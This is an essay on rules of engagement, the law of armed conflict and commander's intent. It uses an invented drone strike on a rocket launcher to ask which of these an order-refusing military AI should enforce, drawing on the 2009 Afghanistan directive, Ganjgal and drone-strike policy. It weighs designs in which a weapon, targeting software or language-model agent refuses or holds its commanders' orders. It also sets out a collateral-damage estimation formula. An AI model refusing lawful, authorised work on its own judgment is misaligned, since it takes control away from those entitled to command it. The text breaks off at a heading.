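# Rules of engagement, the law of armed conflict and what a military AI system should refuse

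## Law, rules of engagement and commander's intent

Armed forces use force under several limits at once. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaty and customary rules that bind all parties in war. Rules of engagement (ROE) come from a force's own government and commanders. They state when, where, against whom and how its members may use force in a particular operation, and they are usually stricter than the law. Commander's intent is a short statement of the operation's purpose. All three were developed for human subordinates. Anyone who designs an AI system to refuse some orders from people entitled to command it has to decide which of the three should be grounds for refusal.

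Suppose a colonel orders a night-time drone strike on an enemy rocket launcher parked beside a warehouse. The crew is asleep, the launcher will leave before dawn, and the drone, which carries one small missile, is the only weapon in range. A watchman in the warehouse will probably die. The legal adviser concludes that one civilian death would not be excessive given the launcher's attacks on the supply road, so the order is lawful. But the ROE for this mission prohibit any attack in which civilian harm is foreseeable. The colonel may have forgotten this rule, or may think it wasn't meant for a case like this. The colonel's stated intent is to keep the road open for relief convoys and to leave the townspeople willing to deal with the force. What should an AI system that can refuse orders do?

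The case is invented, but armies do have rules like this one to draw on. Officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drafted the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) for any nation to use. Its first example of a standard stricter than the law is a ban on attacks with any foreseeable collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property).

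### The law

Cole and colleagues list six recurring principles of the law of armed conflict: military necessity, humanity, bans on certain weapons, distinction, proportionality and precautions. The last three matter most when someone has to decide on a particular strike.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from direct attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. An attacker may not target combatants who are out of the fight, for instance because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to go on. The launcher is a military objective because it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage.

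An attack can be lawful under the proportionality rule even if it may kill civilians. The rule prohibits an attack when the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the law does not set a number of deaths at which harm becomes excessive.

Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians even when the first two tests favour striking. The attacker must choose weapons and methods that limit the harm as far as is feasible, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and choose another target if it offers the same advantage at less risk. In the launcher case, the same strike could well be unlawful if a smaller missile were in range, or if the launcher were staying until the watchman's shift ended.

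These principles belong to the legal floor, the minimum restraint that the law requires and that no order or policy can lower. This minimum varies slightly between states, because they have joined different treaties and read the same treaties differently. Some of the rules also depend on whether a conflict is between states or involves an armed group, and each state's political leadership decides that for its own forces. So a designer who tries to encode "the law" will in practice encode one state's reading of it.

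### Rules of engagement

The Geneva Conventions do not mention ROE, as a West Point author notes in the textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement*. In the Sanremo Handbook's definition, competent authorities issue ROE to help settle when armed forces may act in pursuit of their goals, and within what limits. ROE both grant and withhold authority, but operation orders assign missions and give tactical instructions. ROE are guidance in some nations and lawful commands in others.

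Rules of engagement (ROE) draw on law, policy and military need. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter for US military lawyers, gives examples of each. Some rules restate the law, such as a ban on destroying religious or cultural property. Others reflect policy, as when a government puts certain targets or weapons off limits because it cares about world opinion or fears escalation. Military need might lead a headquarters to restrict a unit on a training exercise to self-defence, so that everybody remembers it is an exercise. The policy layer consists of the limits that command or government adds to the law and can remove, and ROE are the largest part of it.

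Soldiers reading a list of ROE often can't tell which input a given rule came from, and people arguing about ROE in public have the same trouble. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (Military.com, 2026) reports that on the day US defence secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "stupid rules of engagement", Human Rights Watch warned that dismissing ROE in public can read as minimising the legal limits that protect civilians. The warning makes sense because ROE often repeat the law. If the list were scrapped, the law would still apply, but soldiers would lose the place where they were most likely to see it.

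Cole and colleagues' eleven-step model targeting checklist also mixes law and policy. Step 6 asks whether the ROE and the targeting directive permit collateral damage, which is a policy question in the launcher case. Step 10 asks whether the expected harm would be excessive, which is the legal test of proportionality. Failing either step leads to the same instruction, "DO NOT ATTACK". The launcher strike fails at step 6, so an officer working down the list would never reach the question of whether it was lawful.

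Drafters also disagree about whether commanders may use a measure that the ROE do not address. The Sanremo Handbook takes a restrictive approach, under which commanders must assume that they have no authority for such a measure beyond self-defence. The United States takes a deliberately permissive approach in its standing ROE, the permanent baseline rules that apply until commanders supplement them for a mission. These date from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) has released them in redacted form. They let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or a supplemental measure (an addition to the standing ROE that grants or withholds a particular authority) restricts it. A machine given the same list of rules, with no instruction on how to treat measures they do not address, could follow either approach.

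### Commander's intent

*ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine on command, defines commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired military end state. It lets subordinates work towards the commander's desired results without further orders when the plan no longer fits the situation. Commanders write it themselves and, where possible, deliver it in person. It should probably be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The narrator of *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent*, a Marine Corps University training module, calls it the most enduring part of the mission.

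A commander's intent both limits and frees subordinates, because it sets the bounds within which they may use initiative. Those bounds can be very loose. The Army's example is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of April 1864. Grant asked Sherman to break up Johnston's army, get as far as he could into enemy country and damage its war resources, and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way". The letter contained nothing like a list of permitted targets. Sherman replied within a week with a plan that showed he had understood.

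The boundary between commander's intent and ROE is also unclear. Cole and colleagues allow a commander to impose a stricter standard on civilian harm through a statement of intent, so a limit like the one that stops the launcher strike could appear in either the ROE or the statement of intent.

| | Law of armed conflict | ROE | Commander's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | States, by treaty and custom | National authorities, or an international organisation with their agreement | The commander, personally |
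| Who can change it | States collectively; no commander | The approving authority; commanders below may tighten a rule but not exceed it | The same commander, within the intent of higher levels |
| How fast | Usually years or decades | By message; often fluid in the first days of an operation | At once, by voice if necessary |
| How precise | Some flat bans, several open standards such as "excessive" | Numbered rules that can name ranges, weapons and nationalities | A brief paragraph on purpose and end state |

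ROE are the most awkward of the three for an engineer because they are the easiest to turn into code but can be out of date by the next message.

### Self-defence, hostile act and hostile intent

Every set of ROE on the Sanremo model must include rules on self-defence. These are less precise because they depend on judging what somebody else is doing or is about to do. A hostile act is an attack, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack. Either one triggers the right to use force in self-defence, whether the threat is to a single soldier or a whole unit. Cole and colleagues say that an observer must find both capability and intention, and must reasonably believe, on the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent. Signs may include aiming a weapon, closing to firing range or illuminating a ship with radar, but they say no checklist can settle the matter. They suggest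 ways to find out more, such as a radio query, a warning, or a change of course to see whether the other side follows.

The US standing ROE allow self-defence in a wider range of cases. A hostile act includes force used to impede the mission of US forces, and a threat of such force counts as hostile intent. An "imminent" threat need not be immediate or instantaneous. Unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units, although they may limit individual self-defence by their members. Some other nations let higher authority restrict unit self-defence as well.

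Self-defence has its own test of proportionality, which is easy to confuse with the one above. Force used in self-defence is proportionate if its nature, duration and scope do not go beyond what is needed to deal with the threat. This test does not involve weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

The launcher case can change within a minute. If the crew wakes up and starts aiming at the colonel's base, the strike becomes self-defence, and the ROE's stricter limits on civilian harm generally no longer apply, though the limits in the law of armed conflict still do. A system enforcing the ROE would therefore have to recognise hostile intent before it could select which rule to enforce, and the drafters of the ROE declined to reduce hostile intent to a list.

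### The soldier's duty to refuse

Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, which is one that any ordinary person would plainly recognise as illegal. The usual example is an order to shoot prisoners. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, similarly wrote in a memorandum that American service members must refuse "clearly illegal orders" to commit violations of the law of war. He also told them not to read an order as implicitly authorising a violation if another reading was reasonably available, and to raise questions through the proper channels when appropriate.

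The duty to refuse an order is narrow and concerns violations of the law. Ney did tell service members to adhere to ROE, but his reason was that lawyers have already reviewed ROE for consistency with the law of war. The colonel had no authority to give his order to the sergeant at the drone's controls, because commanders may restrict the ROE issued to them but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. Still, the order is not manifestly unlawful to a sergeant with a legal adviser's opinion in hand, and the natural response is to ask about it. Cole and colleagues likewise require commanders to request a change or clarification immediately when they doubt that the ROE suit the situation.

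The two alternatives to carrying out an order are refusing, which means declining it no matter who gives it, and holding, which means stopping until someone with the authority approves it. A sergeant with a radio can usually hold, but whether a machine can depends a good deal on the kind of machine.

### Three kinds of refusing system

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without further human input. It refuses by not firing. If no other weapon is in range, its refusal means the target is not attacked. The drone here is the only weapon in range, so if it refuses, the launcher will be gone by morning.

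Targeting software proposes targets, or checks the ones that staff propose, before a person decides whether to strike. It refuses by blocking a recommendation. The colonel may be able to override the block or send the strike through by another route, so the effect of a refusal depends on how the headquarters organizes its work.

A language-model agent is a text-based AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out with other software. The colonel's staff might ask one to draft the strike order and assign the drone. It refuses by declining the task. But it may be several steps away from the weapon and have only the information in its instructions, so if nobody mentions the watchman, it has no reason to refuse.

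American policy on autonomous weapons cites both law and ROE without ranking them. According to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, a commentary on the manual's 2022 revision, Defense Department policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and applicable ROE. These duties fall on people and do not settle what the weapon itself should refuse to do.

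A designer could have the system refuse only what the law forbids. It would then carry out the launcher strike, perhaps after alerting the colonel to the ROE, and leave the chain of command to deal with the breach. The system could instead refuse whatever the ROE forbid, so the drone would not fire unless the authority behind the rule lifted it in time. Or it could refuse what departs from the commander's intent. It would then have to weigh how much destroying the launcher would help the relief road against how much the watchman's death would damage the colonel's standing in the town.

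## Where rules of engagement are stricter than the law

The mission rule that stops the launcher strike bans any attack that would foreseeably harm civilians. Governments and commanders also go beyond the law by ruling out certain targets, places and weapons, demanding more certainty before an attack, and keeping decisions at a higher level. Carswell (2014), in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*, writes that professional armed forces see the law only as the outer boundary of what they may do. Carswell is a former military lawyer who dealt with the American and Canadian forces for the Red Cross.

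### Kinds of added restriction

In the spring of 1965, American pilots over North Vietnam could see the enemy building anti-aircraft missile sites but did not have permission to bomb them. The sites were clearly military objectives under the law. President Lyndon Johnson's administration prohibited the strikes because it feared killing Soviet technicians and drawing Moscow further into the war. It changed its mind that July, after a missile shot down an American aircraft.

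The same administration drew zones around Hanoi and Haiphong in which pilots needed Washington's approval to attack anything. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal issued a tactical directive in Afghanistan that barred foreign troops from entering or firing on a mosque, or any other religious or historical site, except in self-defence. The law also protects such places, but they can lose that protection if the enemy uses them for military purposes. Under the directive, foreign troops could not enter or fire on even a mosque that the Taliban used as a headquarters, except in self-defence.

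Limits on weapons often apply only in certain circumstances. McChrystal allowed bombs, artillery and mortars against residential compounds only under a short list of conditions, which remain classified. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter for US military lawyers, gives the example of a task-force commander who restricts unobserved indirect fire, meaning artillery or mortar fire at a target that no observer can see. The commander's superiors had left such fire unrestricted. The law doesn't ban it outright either, although an attacker who can't see the target will find it harder to take the precautions the law requires.

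An identification standard sets how sure an attacker must be of the target. American troops who invaded Iraq in 2003 carried a card that required "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military target. This is close to the law, which, as Carswell explains, requires all feasible checks but not certainty. Christopher Amore, a lawyer who had led an Army platoon in Iraq, describes a much stricter standard in his 2013 article *Rules of Engagement*. Pilots in Afghanistan could not attack a fixed target unless they themselves saw the enemy firing from it. A report from the troops under fire was not enough. Some patrol leaders therefore had their soldiers step briefly into view so that the insurgents would shoot while the pilot was watching.

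Other rules allow an action but restrict who may authorise it. Under the US standing ROE, only the president or the secretary of defense may authorise collective self-defence, the defence of designated foreign forces or civilians. Suppose an American platoon sees a militia attack an allied patrol, and nobody has declared the militia hostile. Unless the president or the secretary has already extended protection to that ally, the platoon may lack authority to intervene, even if doing so would be lawful.

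### Collateral damage estimation and casualty thresholds

A civilian casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher-level approval. American forces have called it the non-combatant casualty cut-off value.

Applying a threshold requires a forecast of civilian deaths. The US military makes this forecast with a procedure called collateral damage estimation, which has five levels, according to a 2009 Joint Staff briefing that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained and published. Analysts stop at the first level where they estimate that the risk to civilians is low.

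1. They confirm what the target is, check it against a list of protected places and look for civilians and civilian buildings nearby.
2. They compare the distance to the nearest civilian building with the hazard radius of a broad class of weapon, such as guided bombs. Beyond that radius, the method puts the chance of a serious or fatal injury below about one in ten.
3. They repeat the comparison for the particular weapon they would use.
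4. They look for ways to shrink the danger area, such as a fuse that detonates the bomb underground or a different direction of attack. They also consider how far walls would shield people.
5. If a civilian building still lies inside the danger area, they estimate how many people the strike would harm.

The calculation at the fifth level is a multiplication:

expected casualties = people per unit of floor area × floor area affected × casualty factor

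The population density comes from tables that list types of building by day and by night. The casualty factor reflects how likely the damage is to harm the people inside. In the launcher case, using invented figures, a warehouse at night might hold one person per 5,000 square feet, the blast might reach 10,000 square feet, and the factor might be one half, which gives an estimate of one casualty. Analysts who have watched the building and seen a single watchman have better information than the table.

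The result is less precise than it looks. The briefing's list of limitations includes weapons that malfunction or miss, and people who enter the area after the analysts have finished.

Michael Gordon of the New York Times reported in July 2003 that, during that year's invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, for any planned airstrike likely to kill more than thirty civilians. They proposed more than fifty such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. In 2016 Pentagon officials told USA Today that, in several areas of the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the military had begun to permit strikes that might cause ten civilian casualties.

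A threshold counts only the expected civilian harm, while the proportionality test weighs that harm against the military advantage, so neither number measures what the law allows. A strike expected to kill five civilians to kill one sentry would be far below the 2003 threshold and very probably unlawful. A strike expected to kill thirty-five might be lawful if it destroyed the headquarters directing a major offensive. In the launcher case, the colonel would decide under a threshold of thirty and somebody more senior would decide under a threshold of zero, but the legal adviser would give the same answer under both.

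The mistake is still easy to make, because the 2009 briefing ends with a single question for the commander about whether the harm would be excessive and whether the ROE require a decision from the next level up. An officer who hears "below the threshold" could think it answers both parts.

### The 2009 tactical directive

On 4 May 2009, American aircraft bombed the village of Gerani, in Afghanistan's Farah province, during a long firefight. At least 26 civilians died, and U.S. Central Command (2009) conceded that nobody would ever establish the exact number. Its investigators judged the strikes lawful, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2009) reported. They still recommended a policy stricter than the law, under which forces facing no direct or imminent threat would treat avoiding civilian casualties as fundamental to the mission's success.

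McChrystal took command of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) on 15 June and signed his directive on 2 July. *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints the released parts. McChrystal called civilian harm a legal and moral issue, but his main argument was strategic. He wrote that the Taliban could not defeat the coalition militarily, but that the coalition could defeat itself by turning the population against it. He accepted that restraint would put his troops at some risk, and argued that an alienated population would put them at far more.

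The directive combined ROE with commander's intent. Some parts were firm rules, such as those on mosques and compounds and one that left entry into Afghan houses to Afghan forces. But McChrystal also wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation and that he expected his troops, down to the most junior, to act on his intent.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, if Taliban fighters retreated into a residential compound, for example, NATO troops could break contact and wait for them to come out instead of calling for aircraft. Air support was meant for forces in imminent danger of being overrun, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). A note in the directive still allowed commanders to protect their troops in self-defence when no other option would counter the threat.

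The policy became known as "courageous restraint". Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, measured its effect with ISAF records from January 2009 to January 2010. They divided civilian casualties by the number of combat incidents so that a drop in fighting would not be mistaken for greater care. ISAF caused about 0.04 civilian casualties per incident before the policy and about 0.02 after it, while the rate for insurgents stayed at roughly 0.15.

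The fall is large, but it's hard to credit all of it to the directive. Felter and Shapiro date its start to late May, before McChrystal had taken command or signed the directive. They attribute the fall to the command's new emphasis on civilian casualties, which seems plausible. There was also no comparison group of units without the policy. Felter had led ISAF's counterinsurgency advisory team, so he was judging a campaign he had taken part in.

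Later figures suggest the same and have similar problems. Christopher Kolenda and David Petraeus, McChrystal's successor, wrote that civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41 percent between 2010 and 2012, while American losses in ground engagements fell by 22 percent. The United Nations found that civilian casualties from Western air operations fell by 42 percent from 2011 to 2012. Air operations still killed 126 civilians in 2012, 51 of them children. Total civilian deaths fell by 12 percent that year, which the UN linked to less ground fighting and fewer suicide attacks as well as fewer airstrikes.

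Better evidence supports McChrystal's claim that harming civilians leads to more attacks. Felter and Shapiro report that when coalition forces harmed civilians in Iraq, a typical incident led to about two extra insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks. It also led to fewer tips from the public. ISAF's advisers found in 2010 that civilian deaths caused by ISAF increased attacks on the coalition for fourteen weeks.

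### Did the directive cost soldiers' lives?

Many soldiers thought so, and Amore collects their complaints. Firefights that used to last half an hour went on much longer because the Taliban had learned that aircraft and artillery were less likely to come. One unit under mortar fire at night asked for an illumination round, which lights up the ground, and headquarters refused in case the falling canister hurt someone. The same unit later asked for smoke to hide behind. Headquarters agreed, but had the shells aimed a kilometre away, where they were useless.

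Felter and Shapiro, who favour the policy, describe a harder case. A Ranger platoon took fire from a thick-walled building, and one Ranger was seriously wounded. The platoon's own weapons couldn't get through the walls, so it asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead. Headquarters refused and told it to withdraw. Since the platoon could withdraw, the self-defence exception arguably didn't apply. If so, the directive transferred risk from civilians to soldiers, as McChrystal had designed it to. Felter and Shapiro also concede that limits on firepower protected the Taliban, and that this probably contributed to a rise in total civilian deaths in the first year, since insurgents caused most of those deaths.

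But McChrystal did not impose all of the restrictions that soldiers resented. When Petraeus reviewed the rules in 2010, he found them generally sound and concluded that lower-level commanders had been adding their own limits. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* also reports a concern that some troops had been so cautious that they avoided calling for aircraft even when it was appropriate. The illumination round looks like such a case, because no rule in the released text would clearly forbid it.

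No published figure separates the deaths these rules caused from other deaths. American deaths rose in 2009 and 2010, but so did the number of American troops and the amount of fighting they did.

### The battle of Ganjgal

Critics of the directive most often cited the battle of Ganjgal, a village near the Pakistani border. Just after dawn on 8 September 2009, about 90 Afghan soldiers and border police and a dozen American trainers walked into an ambush there. Nine Afghans and five Americans died, one of the Americans from his wounds a month later. The trainers had called repeatedly for artillery. Dakota Meyer, a Marine who received the Medal of Honor for his part in the battle, recalled hearing the command post tell Lieutenant Michael Johnson that his target was too close to the village, and Johnson reply that he would die without the shells. Johnson and the three men with him were killed.

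The directive's released text did not require that refusal. Insurgents with machine guns, mortars and rocket-propelled grenades had pinned the group down from the village and the slopes above, and the self-defence note covers a threat that no other option can counter.

The Army and Marine colonels who investigated the battle also concluded that the directive was not the reason. They found that the base commander was on leave and his deputy was elsewhere, according to Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, a reprint of a McClatchy news service report. Two majors were responsible for the operations centre but kept leaving it, and a night-shift captain ran it for more than four hours after the fighting began. The centre authorised four artillery salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective, and then none from 6:39 a.m. until 4:15 p.m. A non-commissioned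 officer in charge of fire support and an Air Force controller both tried to help immediately, but higher echelons overruled them, according to the findings quoted in *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010). The military's public summary, DVIDS's *Ganjgal investigation findings released*, puts more weight on the failure to involve the right people in planning fire and air support beforehand.

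The rules may still have played a part. One of the majors said he had refused artillery because he didn't know where friendly troops were, because radio calls were garbled or incomplete, and because the targets were near the village. *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010) takes up the first reason and suggests that he was afraid of hitting his own side. But McChrystal had told officers to worry about the third, nearness to a village. Amore adds that the investigation found that leaders in the battle thought the ROE constrained them, although one of the officers later reprimanded denied feeling constrained. On balance, the evidence suggests that the rules were misapplied. The command post had lost track of the battle, and the directive may have made it easier to refuse requests for artillery.

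Another rule, about who controls aircraft, probably did more damage. A helicopter gunship was minutes away, but an officer declined to divert it because it was assigned to another operation and the requests had not come through his brigade headquarters. The investigators called this decision "technically correct on procedural grounds" and "devastating in its consequences". Properly authorised air support took more than an hour to arrive, and the investigators thought it highly probable that Johnson and his companions died in that time. The officer's refusal had nothing to do with protecting civilians. Software that enforced the same rule without exceptions would also have refused the requests.

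### What a breach means

If the colonel's drone fires at the launcher and the watchman dies, the colonel has disobeyed an order. He has not broken the law of armed conflict if the legal adviser was right that the harm was not excessive. Carswell defines ROE as orders, and they are enforced through military discipline. In American forces, disobeying a lawful order is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and a court-martial can impose up to two years' confinement for violating a general order. In states that treat ROE as guidance, an officer may have to justify departing from them, but the departure is not automatically chargeable as disobedience.

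A serious violation of the law of armed conflict can be a war crime, which foreign and international courts may be able to try. A superior's order is usually no excuse, and permission under the rules of engagement is not a defence.

Not every violation of the law is a war crime, however. Felter and Shapiro write that failing to distinguish civilian from military targets is one under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. This is too broad. The treaty's gravest category covers people who attack civilians wilfully, or who launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be excessive. (The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it.)

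In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The American military's investigation found that some personnel had violated both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against sixteen people, but said there had been no war crime because the personnel had not known they were attacking a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières disputed that the military could judge its own case and asked for an independent inquiry.

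The legal consequences are therefore quite different, but training can leave soldiers unaware of the difference. Carswell wants armed forces to build the law into ordinary military guidance so thoroughly that the guidance need not mention it. He argues that an artillery manual written this way will do more for compliance than one that quotes treaties. The US chapter gives the opposite advice for ROE, saying they should not restate the law except where a particular point needs emphasis. Carswell is probably right about what changes behaviour, but soldiers trained his way may follow the law without being able to say which of their rules are law.

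### The drone-strike guidance of 2013 and its successors

In May 2013 President Barack Obama approved guidance for strikes on terrorism suspects outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities", a category his administration defined. The guidance applied to drone strikes in countries such as Yemen. Before a strike, officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. They also had to conclude that capture was not feasible and that the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans.

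This was far stricter than the proportionality rule. The White House described the standards as "policy" in the title of its published summary, and reserved the president's power to act outside them in extraordinary circumstances.

In September 2014, after reports that an American strike had killed civilians in the Syrian village of Kafr Daryan, Michael Isikoff of Yahoo News asked the White House whether the near-certainty standard had applied. A spokeswoman said it had not, because Syria counted as an area of active hostilities. The law of armed conflict still applied there, but it had never required near certainty. To readers who had mistaken the standard for a legal duty, the answer sounded like an exemption from the law.

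Naz Modirzadeh, a scholar of international law at Harvard, had described this kind of confusion a few months earlier in her article *Folk International Law* (2014). After the attacks of September 2001, she writes, the US government claimed to be in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda that could extend to many countries. Critics argued that human rights law bound the United States abroad, and that away from real battlefields it could legally kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat. The US government never accepted this as law. Over the following decade, she argues, both sides gradually adopted a mixture of terms from human rights law, the law of self-defence and the law of armed conflict. She calls this mixture, which sounded legal but bound nobody, "folk international law".

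Modirzadeh saw the 2013 guidance as the product of this drift. It offered critics much of what they had wanted in practice. Many welcomed it, and in exchange they stopped arguing about what the law required. The government could decide where the standards applied and could withdraw them, which would leave critics who had relied on policy with little legal basis for objecting. She also worried that people who believe the law of armed conflict forbids all civilian deaths will misjudge lawful attacks and may stop taking the law's actual limits seriously.

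After the Syria announcement, Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor who had served in Obama's Justice Department, replied on the website Just Security that the administration had not blurred the line between law and policy. It had said openly that the standards were policy, went beyond the law and applied only in certain places. A government is free to be more careful than the law requires, and doing so in Yemen does not oblige it to do the same in Syria.

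Lederman seems right about the official documents, but Modirzadeh's argument doesn't require officials to have been confused. It requires only that everyone else heard legal-sounding words and naturally took them to describe the law, as the Syria episode suggests many people did. Another answer to her is that policy sometimes becomes law. Customary law grows out of what states do in the belief that they are legally obliged to do it, so years of applying the near certainty standard might in principle have produced a new rule. But by labelling the standard as policy, Washington denied that it acted from any such obligation. A third, practical answer is that the guidance may have saved lives whatever anyone called it. That is a good reason to have adopted it, but it doesn't help once a president wants to drop it.

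Presidents changed the guidance several times. In 2017 Donald Trump declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of active hostilities, which exempted them from the guidance, and then replaced the guidance altogether. His version required only "reasonable certainty" that the target was present and dropped the condition that the target pose an imminent threat to Americans. Near certainty of no civilian deaths remained the default, but Charlie Savage of the New York Times reported in 2021 that the plans for particular countries often kept that standard for women and children and applied a lower one to adult men, a distinction between civilians that does not exist in the law of armed conflict.

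Joe Biden suspended these rules on taking office and signed new ones in October 2022. The new rules restored the requirement of near certainty on both points and generally required the president's approval before a suspect could be targeted. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Trump had rescinded Biden's limits and given commanders more freedom to order strikes and raids outside conventional war zones. The treaty rules on proportionality did not change between 2013 and 2025.

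## How rules of engagement are drafted, approved and passed down

Before the rule that stops the launcher strike reached the sergeant at the drone's controls, a government set the aim, staff officers wrote the rule, a lawyer checked it, a commander approved it, and somebody shortened it for a card. Any of them could have changed what the rule means. This chain of drafting and approval also determines who can lift the rule, which matters to any system that holds an order until the right person approves it.

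Actual mission rules are usually secret, so the invented example is easier to follow. Parts of the US standing ROE are classified too, but the main instruction is public, as are sections on self-defence, supplemental measures and the drafting process. *Rules of Engagement*, the chapter for US military lawyers, reprints the public parts.

### From the Pentagon to the task force

The secretary of defense approves the standing ROE. For a particular operation, the secretary can add rules, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sends to a combatant commander, typically the officer in charge of American forces in a region. The combatant commander adds measures and passes all the rules to the commander of a joint task force, which combines units from several services for one mission. The task force commander may add more before sending the rules to the troops.

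Say the president wants the relief convoys to get through without turning the townspeople against the force. The secretary approves rules for the mission, and an official with the necessary authority declares the enemy army a hostile force. American troops may attack a declared hostile force without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent. The launcher's crew is asleep and threatens nobody, so the colonel's strike depends on this declaration.

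So far the rules allow the strike. The task force commander then decides that even a few civilian deaths could close the road, and adds the ban on attacks with foreseeable civilian harm. Commanders who tighten rules that the secretary approved must notify the secretary, through the chairman, as soon as practicable.

The task force commander added the ban, so he or she can lift it. If the secretary had imposed it, the colonel's request would have had to go to the Pentagon, and the launcher would probably have left before an answer came. The rule could be worded identically in both cases, so software that stores the wording without its source could hold the strike but couldn't show the colonel who can release it.

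### Supplemental measures

The task force commander's ban is a supplemental measure. In the US system, supplemental measures that only the president, the secretary or a combatant commander can approve generally permit an operation, tactic or weapon that the standing ROE restrict. Lower commanders, such as a task force commander, can use supplemental measures only to restrict what troops could otherwise do, unless a higher commander has withheld that power.

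A unit commander can also use a supplemental measure to limit self-defence by individual members, for example by telling sentries not to fire without an order.

A commander who needs more authority can request it through the chain of command, and any headquarters along the way can turn the request down. The US chapter advises lawyers to explain what the senior planners could not have foreseen, since they will reasonably believe they have already chosen the most suitable rules. It also warns against asking lightly for anything that needs approval from the president or the secretary. Sometimes a higher headquarters replies that the unit already has the authority it wants.

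### The planning cell and the lawyer

Operations officers are responsible for writing American ROE. At a joint headquarters, the director of operations runs the ROE planning cell with help from the staff judge advocate, the command's senior lawyer. According to the US chapter, every section of the command should have someone in the cell. Cole and colleagues suggest a similar group, led by operations staff, with legal and policy advisers and specialists in land, air, sea, space or cyber operations as the mission requires.

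The cell works alongside the officers planning the operation. It reads the existing rules and the political and legal guidance from above, then works out what authority each possible plan would require. The staff wargame each plan against the enemy's likely responses to find authorities the unit lacks. They also consider what would happen to the plan if a superior refused to grant them. Somebody should have asked at this stage about a launcher parked beside an occupied building. The cell could then have proposed an exception, or suggested that the task force commander decide such cases personally.

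The legal adviser checks that the rules fit the law, the political mandate and national policy. This includes working out the mission's legal basis and whether there is an armed conflict, and if so, what kind. The ban on foreseeable civilian harm would easily pass this review, because a rule can be much stricter than the law and still be consistent with it. A lawyer's approval therefore doesn't mean that the law requires the rule. Someone compiling rules for what an AI system should refuse could easily assume it does, since every rule in the order will have had the same approval.

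The commander makes the final decision on ROE because the rules divide risk between soldiers, civilians and the mission, which a lawyer has no authority to do. Staffs still often hand the drafting to the lawyer, but the lawyer "cannot do it alone", a phrase used in the US chapter about requests for new measures.

Martins (1994), an Army lawyer, gives one reason for this in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*. He argues that serving as prosecutors gives military lawyers less incentive to learn the technical facts that good rules depend on, such as weapon ranges and the likely signs of hostile intent. A lawyer drafting the launcher rule alone might not know that only one drone can reach that stretch of road, or that launchers usually move before dawn.

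### The annex and the card

Approved rules go into an annex or appendix of the operation order, the document that gives units their tasks. The US chapter tells drafters to keep other material out of the rules. Strategy belongs in the commander's guidance, and tactical control measures such as phase lines (lines on the map used to coordinate an advance) belong in the coordinating instructions. Safety rules for handling weapons belong in a unit's standard procedures.

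Commanders don't always keep to these divisions. In Panama in January 1990, after an accidental shot killed a soldier, an American division commander issued a memorandum headed "Weapons Safety" forbidding troops to load a round into the chamber unless contact with an enemy or criminal was imminent. Six days later, three soldiers fired into the air over Panama City with no enemy nearby, and a bystander died. Courts-martial convicted two of them of breaking the order, among other offences. An appeal court observed that the memorandum had in effect modified the ROE, but software that loaded only the ROE annex would have missed the change.

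Soldiers rarely see the annex and instead get a card with a short, unclassified summary of the rules for their mission. The US chapter recommends writing the card in common words, with direct instructions and one idea per sentence. Soldiers can't consult the card in a firefight, so they use it mainly in training and as a reminder beforehand.

Shortening a rule can change it. The annex in the launcher case prohibits any attack in which civilian harm is foreseeable. Cole and colleagues offer a template card for armed conflict, with blanks for the mission, the area and the permitted targets. Its line on civilians reads "Minimize incidental injury or death of civilians and collateral damage to civilian objects." If a staff officer fills in the blanks and leaves that line alone, the sergeant will take it to mean that some harm is acceptable as long as it is small. The card would then omit the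 task force commander's ban and keep roughly the law's own duty to take precautions. A targeting system loaded from the card might allow the strike, which the annex would have blocked.

### The Sanremo method

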